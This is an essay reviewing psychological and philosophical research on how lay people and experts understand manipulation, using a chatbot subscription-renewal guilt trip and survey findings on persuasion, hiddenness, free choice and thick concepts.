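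In the four-country study, answers were spread across the categories in much the same way regardless of country, age, gender, education or politics. Osman reports that more men than women gave marketing examples (106 against 72), but that comparison doesn't account for how many men and women were in the sample. Since men and women otherwise answered similarly, the most likely explanation is that more men took part.

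The 27-country study also asked people to rate their experiences, including how aware they had been of the manipulation and how freely they had chosen. Place of residence, age, gender, religiosity, politics and education did not reliably predict most of these ratings, and *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* takes this to suggest "near universally shared beliefs". That is a large claim for a study of 961 people, an average of about 36 per country, because samples that small would reveal only large national differences.

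People can also agree on an example without sharing a concept. Subliminal advertising is manipulation under most of the expert definitions, so Ruth and Omar could both have given it as an example and still disagreed about Martin's chatbot.

In *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* (2024), Osman and Bechlivanidis supplied the contexts themselves in three studies of 222, 377 and 283 people. Participants rated how far each context involved manipulating behaviour without awareness, and then how much free choice, conscious intention, conscious control and responsibility it left. They also rated their certainty, satisfaction and concern.

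The first study asked about manipulation in general, and people suspected it most in research and therapy. The other two asked about situations people had experienced themselves, and suspicion was highest for media and marketing. This may only be because far more people have seen an advert than have met a hypnotist. Since the two questions were asked in different studies, other differences between the studies could also have contributed. Age, gender, education, politics and religiosity again played no substantive role.

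People give different answers about where manipulation happens depending on whether they are thinking about the world or their own lives. A panel member who reads a stranger's conversation takes a stance somewhere between the two, which is a reason for caution about panels.

### Whether people think manipulation must be hidden

None of Osman's studies can show whether ordinary people agree with Omar that manipulation has to be hidden, because her questions ask only about influence outside people's awareness. The answers show that people readily count hidden influence as manipulation, but not whether they would say the same of an open guilt trip.

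Jongepier and Klenk distinguish between knowing about an influence and noticing it as it happens. Someone can know that Facebook is trying to steer them, and say so if asked, but fail to notice it during an hour of scrolling. People who describe unconscious manipulation presumably know about it in the first sense, which is how they can report influence they were unaware of at the time. The word "hidden" is therefore ambiguous in a question to a panel, since an influence can be common knowledge and still go unnoticed when it matters.

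Jongepier and Klenk also point out that people complain of manipulation by adverts even when they recognise what the adverts are doing, such as one for camping gear shown just after an outdoor documentary. If manipulation had to be hidden, this complaint would misuse the word. But this is two philosophers' report of how people talk, and ratings from a sample of ordinary people would be better evidence.

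*Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to supplying them. The researchers asked 164 British adults to imagine someone trying to get them to do something that would benefit the persuader, such as handing over money or working for free. Participants then rated 40 techniques on a scale where 1 was persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. They also rated how hidden the persuader's intentions would be and how much choice they themselves would have. The table gives the average ratings for seven techniques. Higher numbers mean more hidden intentions and less choice.

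| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | How hidden | How little choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving logical reasons | 1.92 | 3.54 | 3.33 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 5.06 | 2.94 |
| Compliments or flattery | 3.64 | 4.13 | 2.65 |
| Persistence | 4.17 | 2.34 | 3.44 |
| Making the person feel guilty | 4.49 | 3.13 | 3.69 |
| Peer pressure | 4.87 | 2.66 | 3.61 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 1.71 | 4.31 |

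Guilt is the most useful technique for Martin's case. People placed it close to the manipulation mark and thought it fairly open, and they agreed about it more than about any other technique except threats. They rated being friendly and helpful as the most hidden of the 40 techniques, and humour as the second most hidden, but placed both nearer to persuasion. So these participants did not treat hidden intentions as sufficient for manipulation, and did not seem to treat them as necessary either.

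Muir and colleagues had predicted that people would see manipulative and coercive techniques as more covert than others, but they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the influence scale and covertness. That correlation seems to compare people rather than techniques, so it shows only that people who gave higher influence ratings overall did not also see more concealment overall. It would also miss a pattern in which covertness peaked at manipulation, in the middle of the scale, and fell on both sides. The averages for single techniques are better evidence, and they show no such peak, since the techniques rated nearest to 4 range from fairly hidden to very open.

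An average near 4 on the scale could mean that everyone chose manipulation, or that half chose persuasion and half coercion. The second is unlikely for guilt, where ratings agreed closely, but people disagreed a good deal about persistence. When Muir and colleagues grouped the ratings statistically, two clusters fitted best, one of persuasion and one of manipulation and coercion together. Ten of the 40 techniques fell into both about equally. Lay assessors may therefore use "manipulative" for some pressure that a philosopher would call coercive.

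Two features of the study's design also limit what it can show about hiddenness. Participants read dictionary definitions of persuasion, manipulation and coercion before rating anything, so their ratings partly reflect those definitions. And the covertness question was about the speaker's intentions, whereas Susser and colleagues care about whether the target is aware of the influence itself. For example, a customer may know what a salesman wants without realizing that the background music is helping him get it.

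Muir and colleagues compared participants who scored highest and lowest on the personality trait *reactance*, a tendency to resist attempts at influence. The high scorers thought the speaker's intentions were more hidden, but they did not clearly place the techniques closer to coercion. The groups had only 21 and 16 people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that assessors can differ over what is hidden without differing much over what is manipulative. It also qualifies Osman's finding that individual differences hardly matter, because she measured demographics rather than personality traits.

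One small experiment did vary how open a message was. In *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, a master's thesis supervised by Klenk, Dekker (2024) showed 100 Dutch people an invented campaign that used social norms to change their energy use. Some saw a version that gave reasons for the campaign's goal, and others saw one that gave none. Leaving out the reasons made people see the campaign's makers as more covert and more indifferent to giving reasons, but did not make them see the campaign as more manipulative.

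This result fits poorly with the hidden-influence account and, unexpectedly, with Klenk's. People who thought the makers were indifferent tended to find the campaign manipulative, as his account predicts. But his account also implies that the version that raised perceived indifference should have raised perceived manipulation, and the experiment found no such increase. With 100 mostly well-educated participants, it could easily have missed a modest effect. Withholding reasons is also a mild kind of concealment, since everyone could still see that the campaign was meant to change how they used energy.

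When Dekker asked people to describe manipulation, they often mentioned trickery and covertness, but neither predicted their ratings. People can use a word consistently and still describe their use of it badly. Omar might define manipulation as "being tricked without knowing it" and then call his mother manipulative for sighing loudly whenever he leaves early. A panel organiser who asks lay assessors for a definition could therefore get one that emphasises covertness more than their actual use of the word does.

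Neither study compares open and disguised versions of the same guilt trip. Without that comparison, the ratings of guilt and peer pressure are the best available evidence, and they favour Ruth. Readers of De Freitas and colleagues' farewell messages also found even openly needy pleas more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, which gives her some further support. None of this evidence rules out that people judge a tactic more harshly when it is hidden.

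### Manipulated and still free

People in these studies often report that someone manipulated them and that they chose freely anyway. Osman had expected more manipulation to go with less free choice. In a second experiment in *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, 198 people from the same four countries rated 16 of the volunteered examples from 0 to 10 for how far the influence worked unconsciously and how far the behaviour resulted from free choice. The two ratings were unrelated. When she repeated the experiment with 100 British people, she found a weak relationship in the expected direction.

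Osman's summary in The Conversation covers eight rating studies, which may include these two, with 1,230 people and more than 14,000 ratings of each kind. Most found no reliable correlation. Only 3.7% of the free-choice ratings were "no free choice at all", and 8.4% were "complete free choice". People in the separate 27-country sample also said they kept some free choice, whatever the context of the manipulation they described. *Impact of personalizing experiences of manipulation outside of awareness on autonomy* (2024) sums up the earlier studies as showing a weak association that leaves "room for free will".

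The missing correlation between unconscious influence and freedom doesn't show whether a person comparing two cases would think the more manipulative one less free. In the experiment with 198 people, Osman averaged each person's ratings over all 16 examples before comparing them, which tests only whether people who see more unconscious influence overall also see less freedom overall. Some people may also tend to give high ratings on both questions, which could hide a real conflict between the two.

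People rated the influence as unconscious to a similar degree in all five contexts, but their ratings of free choice varied. They rated free choice 2.14 points below unconscious influence for therapy, where the examples involved hypnotherapy, but 1.22 points above it for politics. The British replication found the therapy gap again, but the politics gap shrank to about half a point and could have been chance. The marketing results are unusable because the paper reports them in both directions. Osman suggests that people hold on to responsibility for choices that matter to them, such as how to vote, and give it up more easily to a professional such as a hypnotherapist.

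Participants in Muir and colleagues' study thought a guilt trip would leave them only slightly less choice than a set of logical reasons, and they rated even threats near the middle of the scale. That seems too optimistic about threats, but it suggests that when lay people call something manipulation, they don't mean that the target had no choice.

These findings bear on accounts that tie manipulation to lost autonomy, such as Susser and colleagues' argument that manipulation undermines autonomy because it subverts a person's power to decide. About 88% of Osman's free-choice ratings fell between no freedom and complete freedom, as one would expect if manipulation damages autonomy without destroying it. The ratings would count heavily against the argument if "undermines" meant "removes".

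Many philosophers say much the same. Jongepier and Klenk quote Allen Wood's remark that manipulation "influences choice without quite removing it", and David Alm's view that manipulated people keep the control they need to be responsible for their actions. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, go further, objecting to the equation of manipulation with lost autonomy and arguing that a person can be manipulated while fully autonomous. The lay ratings don't establish that, because "free choice" is not the same as autonomy. Martin chose freely in the sense that nothing stopped him from cancelling, but no participant in these studies had to judge the separate question of whether he renewed for reasons he would stand by.

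Another, less philosophical explanation is that people may feel free because they think the attempt failed, since "They manipulated me" can simply mean that someone tried. The Conversation article similarly suggests that people doubt the methods work on them personally. It also reports that the more vividly people imagined being manipulated, the more they thought it cut into their free choice. If this explanation is right, the high ratings of freedom partly reflect people's confidence in themselves, and are weaker evidence of what they mean by "manipulation". Researchers could test this by describing a successful attempt on somebody else and asking readers to rate how manipulated and how free that person was.

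So a lay assessor who says "he could have said no" may still think he was manipulated. Omar made roughly this point about Martin, and Ruth could accept it without changing her vote. If a panel's question treats free choice and manipulation as opposites, it may lead some people who think both were present to vote "not manipulative".

### Deception, lost autonomy and harm

In a survey, Michael Klenk, Sunny Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock asked lay people more directly what they connect with manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk cite the survey in a note as initial evidence that non-philosophers associate manipulation with deception, loss of autonomy and harm. They listed it as under review, and it seems not to have been published since. Their chapter gives no sample size, questions or effect sizes, so the survey is weak evidence.

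An association is also much weaker than a requirement. People associate birds with flying and still call a penguin a bird. Lay people could associate manipulation with deception and still call Martin's guilt trip manipulation, although it deceived nobody. The link with lost autonomy need not contradict Osman's results, since people can think that manipulation typically takes some autonomy from its victims and that they themselves kept plenty of choice. Harm was the only one of the four other ratings that rose with the influence scale in Muir and colleagues' study, but this does not show whether people need to see harm before they call something manipulation.

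The survey's title states a second result, that people perceive online influences as more manipulative than similar offline ones. It is hard to decide whether two influences are similar, and the chapter does not explain how the survey did it. A push notification and a tap on the shoulder may carry the same words, but the notification could also make people think of a company that has been collecting data. People who rate it as more manipulative might be applying the same concept of manipulation to facts they have assumed. If the result holds up, Ruth might judge "You talked to me every night in March" to be more manipulative when it comes from an app than when Martin's sister says it over dinner.

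## Lay and expert beliefs about how persuasion works

Ruth and Omar can mean the same thing by "manipulation" and still vote differently if they disagree about how the mind works. Suppose both define it as influence that bypasses reason, and both read the copywriter's joke about the other customers. Ruth believes charmed people stop thinking about the price, while Omar believes they smile and then think about it as usual, so only Ruth votes "manipulative". Lay and expert assessors could differ for the same reason, since experts have presumably read more psychology.

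### Persuasion knowledge

Researchers call such assumptions *persuasion knowledge*, meaning a person's beliefs about how persuaders work, what they want and which tactics succeed. Despite the name, these beliefs may be false. The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea in 1994. In their model, as Wyre (2001) explains in *What Does 'Folk Wisdom' About Deceptiveness in Advertising Say About Consumers' Willingness-To-Buy?*, people draw on three sets of beliefs when they meet a persuasive message. In Martin's case, these would be beliefs about the app, about the company that sells it, and about how guilt trips work. Only the last set is persuasion knowledge in the strict sense.

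Friestad and Wright proposed that noticing a tactic changes what a message means to the reader, and *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists this among the ways people come to resist persuasion. Martin might read "You talked to me every night in March" as a fond memory until he sees that the line is meant to make him pay. People may also generalise from one bad experience to a belief such as "all advertising is untruthful".

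Much of this knowledge is second-hand. Friestad and Wright thought that people pool their impressions through conversation and the media until a culture has its own "folk wisdom" about persuasion. Wyre's anecdotal evidence is that comedy sketches about fast-talking television salesmen are funny only to viewers who already know the tricks. Wyre also surveyed adults about television adverts that ask viewers to ring a number and order at once. They tended to share a belief that such adverts are slightly deceptive, apparently regardless of whether they had ever bought anything from one. But folk wisdom can spread without anyone checking it. Subliminal advertising makes a good story whether or not it sells anything, and it came up often in Osman's studies.

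Persuasion knowledge includes different kinds of belief. *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* lists beliefs about how effective tactics are and beliefs about how appropriate they are as separate parts of it. *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention*, a 2026 paper, also separates recognising that someone is trying to persuade you from responding critically to it. Omar recognised the guilt trip as quickly as Ruth did but objected to it less. He would therefore get full marks on a test of whether assessors can spot tactics, but his score would not predict his vote.

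Recognising a tactic also does not necessarily protect people from it. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, a systematic review, found seven studies that examined whether understanding advertising affected how young people felt about the advertised product. In five, the young people who understood advertising better liked the product no less. Six of the seven studies carried some risk of bias, and the results may be different for adults.

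People also vary in how readily they use their persuasion knowledge. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The two groups rated brands differently only when a message gave some sign of manipulative intent without making it very obvious. When the gain-focused people were first primed to be suspicious, they reacted much like the loss-focused people. Asking a panel whether a message is manipulative presumably also primes suspicion strongly. This may reduce some differences between assessors while making them all more suspicious than they would be as customers.

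After three decades, the field has found many such effects but explained fewer of them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, say its findings apply well to traditional advertising, but call for more theory about why the effects occur. They also want researchers to look beyond adverts and study content marketing, where a company publishes material that people might read or watch for its own sake. A companion chatbot is even less like a television advert than content marketing is, so Ruth and Omar may be judging it with beliefs they formed about something else.

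### How well lay beliefs match the experts'

Friestad and Wright followed their model with a 1995 study comparing lay people's beliefs about how television advertising influences its audience with those of consumer researchers. The two groups shared many basic beliefs about the psychology of persuasion but differed significantly on some points. This suggests that lay assessors know something about the subject. Their votes could still split, because two people can agree about how adverts generally work and disagree about whether a particular advert is manipulative.

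Psychologists' *elaboration likelihood model* implies that people who like thinking things through are harder to sway with beautiful models and slick graphics, and easier to sway with a good argument. *People have an intuitive understanding of the science of persuasion* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a later study in which Karen Douglas and colleagues at Kent University tested whether ordinary people expect this too. They asked 132 students from outside psychology to rate how much either they or their classmates enjoyed thinking. The students then looked at six adverts that relied on style and estimated how much the adverts would persuade the same people.

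Students who rated people low on thinking predicted that the adverts would persuade those people more. The model predicts the same, though the students had probably never heard of it. The link held after the researchers controlled for how weak-minded or strong-minded the students had said those people were, which suggests that the students weren't just marking down people they had a low opinion of. All six adverts relied on style, so the experiment tested only half of the theory. In a further study, unpublished at the time, Douglas found that people who had to choose a mobile phone advert for keen thinkers picked one with more technical detail, which fits the other half.

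The students also thought that the adverts would sway their classmates far more than themselves. Douglas and colleagues suggest that we notice ourselves stopping to think but can't observe other people's thoughts, so we conclude that other people think less. They prefer this explanation to the more obvious one, vanity. Panel members are in the same position with Martin. They can read his "fair enough" but can't tell how long he thought before typing it.

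When lay people and researchers disagree about how persuasion works, the researchers may be wrong. In *How Advertising Works*, Vakratsas and Ambler reviewed more than 250 articles and books and found little support for the idea that advertising affects people in a fixed sequence, such as first informing them and then making them like the product. A lay person who doubted such a sequence would have disagreed with some experts and been closer to the evidence.

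### Belief in tactics that do not work

Some researchers nevertheless think that lay people systematically see effective manipulation where there is none. In *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, a working paper covering five studies, Khon, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that "persuasion is very hard" and ask why so many people believe that marketers and politicians manipulate them easily. They attribute this belief to *sense-making motivation*, a general desire to understand one's surroundings. People with more of this motivation see more persuasion, including persuasion that isn't happening.

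The designs and figures below come from a poster on an earlier version of the research, Khon, Johnson and Hang's *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (2020), so the working paper's numbers may differ. In most of the studies, participants read short descriptions of eight marketing tactics. Six of the tactics were "valid", meaning that they work, and two were "dubious". One study instead used eight novel tactics, four valid and four dubious. The figures in the table are regression coefficients, and a positive one means that people with a stronger desire to make sense of things gave higher ratings.

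| What people rated | Valid tactics | Dubious tactics |
|---|---|---|
| How common the tactics are | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| How effective they are | 0.64 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Novel tactics | 0.50 | 0.43 (borderline) |
| Effect on oneself or on other consumers | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Tactics described concretely or abstractly | 0.35 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Tactics rated after a test of ability | 0.61 | 0.38 (borderline) |
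| All studies combined (1,333 people) | 0.48 | 0.41 |

All six results for valid tactics are statistically significant, so they are solid. The claim about false alarms depends on the right-hand column, where only two of the six results are significant. This may be partly because two descriptions make a much noisier measure than six, and the combined result is clear. But the largest figure in that column comes from asking how common the dubious tactics are, and the smallest from asking how well they work. Someone who says that a useless tactic is common may be correct, because marketers have folk beliefs too and can waste money on them.

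The two columns are also similar, which suggests that wanting to make sense of the world raises belief in valid and dubious tactics by about the same amount. It doesn't seem to help people tell the two apart. In one study, participants first took either a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes or a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Those who scored higher on either test believed less in the dubious tactics (coefficients of −0.27 and −0.23, the second only just significant) and no less in the valid ones. So a panel organiser who wants accurate beliefs about persuasion would do better to recruit people who are good at working things out than people who most want to make sense of the world.

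Khon and colleagues suggest that the suspicious tendency might be an evolutionary adaptation against trickery. This is plausible, since being fooled usually does more harm than being wary, but modern consumers' ratings of marketing tactics provide little evidence for it. The poster also reports that women and younger people believed in manipulation more because they had a stronger desire to make sense of things. Osman found almost no substantial demographic differences. The two results are compatible if these effects are too small to detect in her samples, and the coefficient linking gender to sense-making was only 0.10.

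In the working paper, people believed in manipulation less when they thought about themselves instead of others, which agrees with the result from Douglas's students, and less when they read concrete descriptions instead of abstract ones. Both conditions made a difference only to people with little desire to make sense of things. A panel that reads Martin's transcript is judging somebody else, which should make its members more inclined to think the message worked, but the transcript is very concrete, which should make them less inclined. These studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

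### Fast appeals and slow ones

The same research group has studied what people believe about how a message is processed, which brings their work closer to the philosophers' definitions. Psychologists often contrast two kinds of thinking. *Two minds, three ways* describes one as automatic, fast and non-conscious and the other as controlled, slow and conscious. They are usually called System 1 and System 2, and theories that rely on the contrast are called *dual-process* theories. Khon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Process Intuitions*, argue that ordinary consumers hold a simplified dual-process theory and use it to decide which persuasion is acceptable.

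Khon and colleagues' poster of the same name reports three studies. In one, people judged 24 marketing tactics, and in another, 25 adverts. They rated how immoral each item was and how far they agreed with five statements about processing, such as "This ad relies on reason". The more a tactic or advert seemed to rely on reason, the less immoral people found it (coefficients of −0.41 for tactics and −0.31 for adverts).

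These two results are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who finds an advert sleazy may be reluctant to agree that it relies on reason. The remaining study partly addresses this problem by comparing two versions of a printed watch advert, one with a celebrity endorsement and one with information. People thought the informative version depended less on automatic processing, considered it less immoral, and reported a more positive change of attitude. It made no difference whether the advert presented the watch as a pleasure or as something useful. But a celebrity endorsement differs from a list of features in many ways besides speed of processing, so the study supports the explanation without ruling out others.

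In the newest version of this work, Khon, Hang and Johnson's *Persuasion Processing Intuitions* (2026), four studies with 1,103 participants found that people object to fast appeals because they find them more threatening to their autonomy. The objection doesn't depend on whether the appeal is unpleasant, since people judged both humour and appeals to pity more harshly than information.

This finding is comparative, so it supports the bypassing account of manipulation less than it seems to, particularly the account's least popular implication, that a harmless joke can be manipulative. People may find a joke more manipulative than a list of product features but not manipulative enough to call it "manipulative". That would fit with Muir and colleagues' results, in which participants placed humour nearer to persuasion than to manipulation. Omar could agree with all of Khon and colleagues' participants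 and still vote "not manipulative".

The questions also fit more than one philosopher's account. An advert that "relies on reason" engages deliberation, as Sunstein requires, and probably reveals reasons, as Klenk requires, so high agreement with the statement could reflect either concern. The immorality score also included the item "I feel manipulated when I encounter this tactic/ad", so we can't tell from it whether people who thought an advert bypassed their reason found it manipulative, wrong, or both.

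On the philosophers' bypassing account, an influence is manipulative if it actually bypasses someone's reason. The ratings measure whether people *believe* that it does, and the lay theory of persuasion is cruder than the expert one. *Two minds, three ways* treats fast and slow thinking as processes that interact, and considers the conditions that trigger each. A frightening photograph of a car crash may work on a driver instantly and then keep her thinking about her phone for a week. A lay assessor who sees only the first effect will say the photograph bypassed her reason, while a psychologist who sees both may say it didn't, even if they share the same philosophical definition of manipulation.

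### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Khon and colleagues' dubious tactics don't work. Lay people who believe they do are wrong about the tactics' effects, but they are wrong to call them manipulative only if a tactic has to succeed to count as manipulation. Calling their beliefs "false positives" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that lay people see manipulation everywhere.

In English, describing something in terms of manipulation doesn't always imply that it worked. "The app manipulated Martin" normally implies that it got something out of him, whereas "the message was manipulative" describes the message and would be true even if he had laughed and cancelled. Likewise, a shop that plays hidden messages to make customers buy more is attempting something manipulative even if they buy nothing extra. Someone who complains about the shop is right about the attempt and, at worst,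 overestimates how good the shop is at it.

Several expert definitions also apply to failed attempts. Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulative action as an *attempt* to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong, and Klenk's depends on what the persuader aims at and disregards. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses "rational manipulation" for a more benign case. A persuader has a true, well-founded belief and wants someone else to share it, so she deliberately omits a fact that the person might wrongly take as strong evidence against it. For example, the copywriter might sincerely think Martin would benefit from another year, but not mention that the app was down for two days in May because he would make too much of it. This description covers only the persuader's beliefs, aims and choice, so it would still apply if Martin read the message and cancelled.

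Khon and colleagues' results give some reason to think ordinary people use the word this way too. In the study of 25 adverts, those that seemed to rely less on reason drew higher immorality ratings, which included feeling manipulated, and less positive changes of attitude (the coefficient linking reliance on reason to attitude was 0.45). People were apparently readier to say they felt manipulated by adverts that did less to persuade them, which would be odd if the word meant successful influence. This evidence is indirect, because people may not notice or admit that an advert has worked on them, and feeling manipulated was only part of the immorality score. A cleaner test would describe the same guilt trip twice, once with a customer who renews and once with a customer who cancels, and ask whether each message was manipulative and whether each customer was manipulated.

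Lay people can still make false accusations, seeing a tactic where nobody intended or used one, such as when they read a clumsy apology as a guilt trip. This differs from believing that a real tactic works when it doesn't, and an assessor could be prone to one error without the other. The closest measure of false accusations is Khon and colleagues' ratings of how common tactics are, but we can't count those ratings as errors without knowing how often marketers actually use the dubious tactics.

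### Whether persuasion by AI is hard

The charge of over-detection also depends on persuasion being hard. That has been a reasonable summary of research on adverts that show everyone the same message, but a chatbot can ask Martin why he wants to leave, respond to his reason, and try something else if that fails.

De Freitas and colleagues' 2025 experiment with companion bots suggests that some persuasion by AI is quite easy. One needy sentence delayed people's goodbyes, so anyone who predicted that it would was right. But keeping a person in a conversation for under a minute is a much smaller achievement than selling a year's subscription or changing a vote.

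A tactic that fails with nearly everyone can also change many people's decisions if it reaches enough of them. Suppose a guilt trip makes one customer in a hundred renew who would otherwise have cancelled. A researcher would call that a weak tactic, and a study of ordinary size might not detect its effect. But if a company sends the message to a million customers, it changes the decisions of ten thousand. Persuasion can therefore be hard even if companies manipulate a lot of people, and lay people who believe that companies do so aren't necessarily wrong about how hard persuasion is.

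Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between manipulative cues and changes in belief or behaviour, so how manipulative a conversation looks is a poor guide to whether it works. Lay assessors who treat every visible tactic as effective will overrate some chatbots, and experts who generalise from how hard it is to persuade people with adverts may underrate others. Neither group could tell from Martin's transcript whether the message worked, because he might have renewed anyway.

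## Whether harm and wrongness are part of the concept

Suppose Ruth and Omar agree completely about how the app's message worked on Martin: it was open, it pressed on his guilt, and he renewed because of it. Omar might still refuse to call it manipulative, because he hears the word as an accusation and doesn't think the app did anything bad enough to deserve one. Ruth might reply that she is only describing a kind of influence, and that whether it was wrong is a separate question.

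Philosophers call words such as "wrong" and "good" *thin*, because they evaluate something without describing it. A *thick* word, such as "cruel", describes and evaluates. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, give the examples of "courageous" and "reckless". Both describe someone as willing to take risks, but "courageous" is praise and "reckless" is criticism. If "manipulative" is thick, anyone who votes "manipulative" has criticised the app, even if they didn't mean to.

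### Whether "manipulative" is an accusation

One argument that manipulation is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, is that people usually express disapproval when they use the word in conversation. Felicia Ackerman adds that several features associated with manipulation, such as deceptiveness and using others for one's own benefit, already seem immoral. On this view, people who understand the word know that manipulation is bad, just as people who understand "kind" know that kindness is good.

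This view allows that manipulation is sometimes justified. Jongepier and Klenk point out that manipulation could be wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it. If you guilt-trip a drunk friend into handing over his car keys, you may have manipulated him and also done the right thing.

Opponents therefore need examples of manipulation that is not wrong in any way. People manipulate sticks and stones, and scientists manipulate research subjects in experiments that an ethics board has approved. Defenders can answer that "manipulate" has several senses and that only the sense that applies to dealings between people is thick.

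Allen Wood describes a politician who silences a heckler at a rally through skilful manipulation when he could have had security remove him. We might well applaud, but that may be because the alternative was to drag the man out. If answering the heckler honestly would have been better still, then something did count against manipulating him. Jongepier and Klenk think artists who set out to produce an effect in their audience are a harder case, since there may be nothing wrong with that at all. Yet a reviewer who calls a tearful film "manipulative" is usually complaining.

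Wood also argues, more generally, that "manipulative" must pick out a kind of influence that we can recognise before deciding whether it is wrong. When someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it's manipulative" is a reasonable and informative answer. If the word already meant "influencing people in a bad way", the answer would do little more than repeat that social media is bad.

The second step is the weak one, because a thick word also describes. "It was wrong because it was cruel" is a good explanation, since it identifies the problem as somebody's suffering and not, say, a broken promise. Jongepier and Klenk accept that the descriptive part of "manipulative" would still be informative, but think the explanation would lose its moral force. If so, an explanation using "cruel" would lose its force too, and cruelty is a standard example of a thick concept. Wood's argument therefore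 can't show that "manipulative" is any more neutral than "cruel".

Many experts use a neutral definition, which doesn't make manipulation harmful or wrong by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates which influences are manipulative from when they are immoral, and Cohen does the same. *On the concept of political manipulation* adopts an explicitly "non-moralized" concept. In marketing, Feurer and Fischer (2021), in *Proposition of a Pleasurable-Ends Model of Manipulation in Marketing*, define manipulation as the use of cues that make a goal more emotionally attractive, so that people are more likely to buy in order to reach it. They ask separately when this is unethical, and single out manipulation that violates consumers' trust. By their definition, an advert that presents running shoes as a way to feel free is manipulation, but it may be ethically acceptable.

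A neutral definition is useful in research because it lets people ask whether a case of manipulation was wrong without assuming the answer. But choosing a definition for that purpose doesn't show what the ordinary word means. Jongepier and Klenk suggest a compromise: grant that manipulation isn't strictly a thick concept, since it is sometimes harmless or even good, but treat it as one anyway, since it is mostly bad. This may help philosophers get on with other questions, but it helps Ruth and Omar less, because they have to judge one message and can't do that from what is mostly true of manipulation.

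### Taking the criticism back

Experiments can test whether criticism is part of a word's meaning. The method comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker suggests by saying it. A speaker can take back a suggestion without contradicting herself. For example, Sally can say "There is the door" and add that she isn't telling you to leave. But she would contradict herself if she said that Tom is a bachelor and added that she wasn't saying he is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

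Willemsen and Reuter applied this test to twelve thick words, including "manipulative". They analysed answers from 779 English speakers, who read sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". Participants rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

| What the speaker said and took back | Average contradiction rating |
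|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation ("There is the door") | 2.70 |
| A suggestion in most situations ("some of the cookies", so not all) | 3.04 |
| That "honest" is praise | 5.57 |
| That "cowardly" is criticism | 6.35 |
| That "manipulative" is criticism | 6.99 |
| Part of a word's meaning (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| That "cruel" is criticism | 7.88 |

The figures for single words come from sentences about a person's character. When the sentence was about Amy's behaviour, "manipulative" averaged 6.93. Both figures are far closer to the rating for couches and furniture than to the ratings for suggestions, so most people apparently think you can't call someone manipulative without meaning something bad by it. This favours Omar's understanding of the word.

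However, Willemsen and Reuter take another explanation seriously. Calling someone manipulative can damage her reputation, so listeners may refuse to excuse a speaker who adds that he meant nothing negative. They would then give a high contradiction rating as a kind of reprimand. Willemsen and Reuter's earlier study, *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, found that people could take back the praise in positive words but not the criticism in negative ones. After three follow-up experiments, they concluded that social norms best explained the difference. The 2021 results showed a smaller gap of the same kind. Some philosophers also think that the evaluation in a thick word is a presupposition or a convention of use, which would be hard to take back even though it is not strictly part of the word's meaning.

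The sentences also had no story attached, so readers probably pictured a typical manipulator. A harder test would describe Wood's politician and have Sally say, "That was manipulative, but I'm not saying anything negative about it." If people found this acceptable, that would suggest they infer the criticism from typical cases. If they still found it contradictory, even the politician's friends would need another word to describe the act without criticizing it. Because "something negative" is a mild phrase, the ratings at most support the view that something counts against manipulation, not that it is always wrong overall.

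### Three ways harm can affect a vote

Harm differs from wrongness because an influence can be wrong without harming anyone. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, separates manipulation that is wrong because it is manipulative from manipulation that is wrong because of its other bad effects. Martin has paid for a year of an app he hardly opens. This modest harm could affect Ruth's vote in any of three ways.

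Harm may be a *criterion* for manipulation, part of what a person means by the word. She would then think influence that leaves someone no worse off can't be manipulation, or at least is less clearly manipulation.

The harm may instead be evidence about the method. A copywriter who wants to sell a man something he doesn't need will struggle to find sound arguments for it, so his buying it makes it more likely that she used something else. Ruth can reason like this even if her concept of manipulation doesn't include harm. Once Ruth knows exactly what the copywriter did and why, the harm should no longer affect her verdict.

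Harm may instead *bias* the rating. Ruth is annoyed that Martin wasted his money, and her annoyance raises her rating, although she would agree if asked that it is irrelevant.

Changing the ending can help to tell these apart. Suppose the company goes bankrupt a week after Martin pays, and nobody could have seen it coming. This leaves Martin much worse off, but it is no evidence about the message. If Ruth becomes surer that the message was manipulative, she is either treating harm as a criterion or biased, and asking her whether the bankruptcy ought to count would help to show which. If the copywriter knew that the company was about to fail, Martin's loss would be good evidence of the copywriter's intentions.

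None of the seven accounts applied earlier to the copywriter's messages makes harm to the target a criterion. *Manipulation in Politics* likewise warns that nudges that benefit people may still be undesirable on balance if they involve manipulation that undermines autonomy. For most experts, then, harm can be evidence of manipulation but is not part of its definition. Lay people may define it differently. The link between harm and the persuasion-to-coercion scale of Muir and colleagues could have arisen for any of the three reasons.

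### A dating app with and without harm

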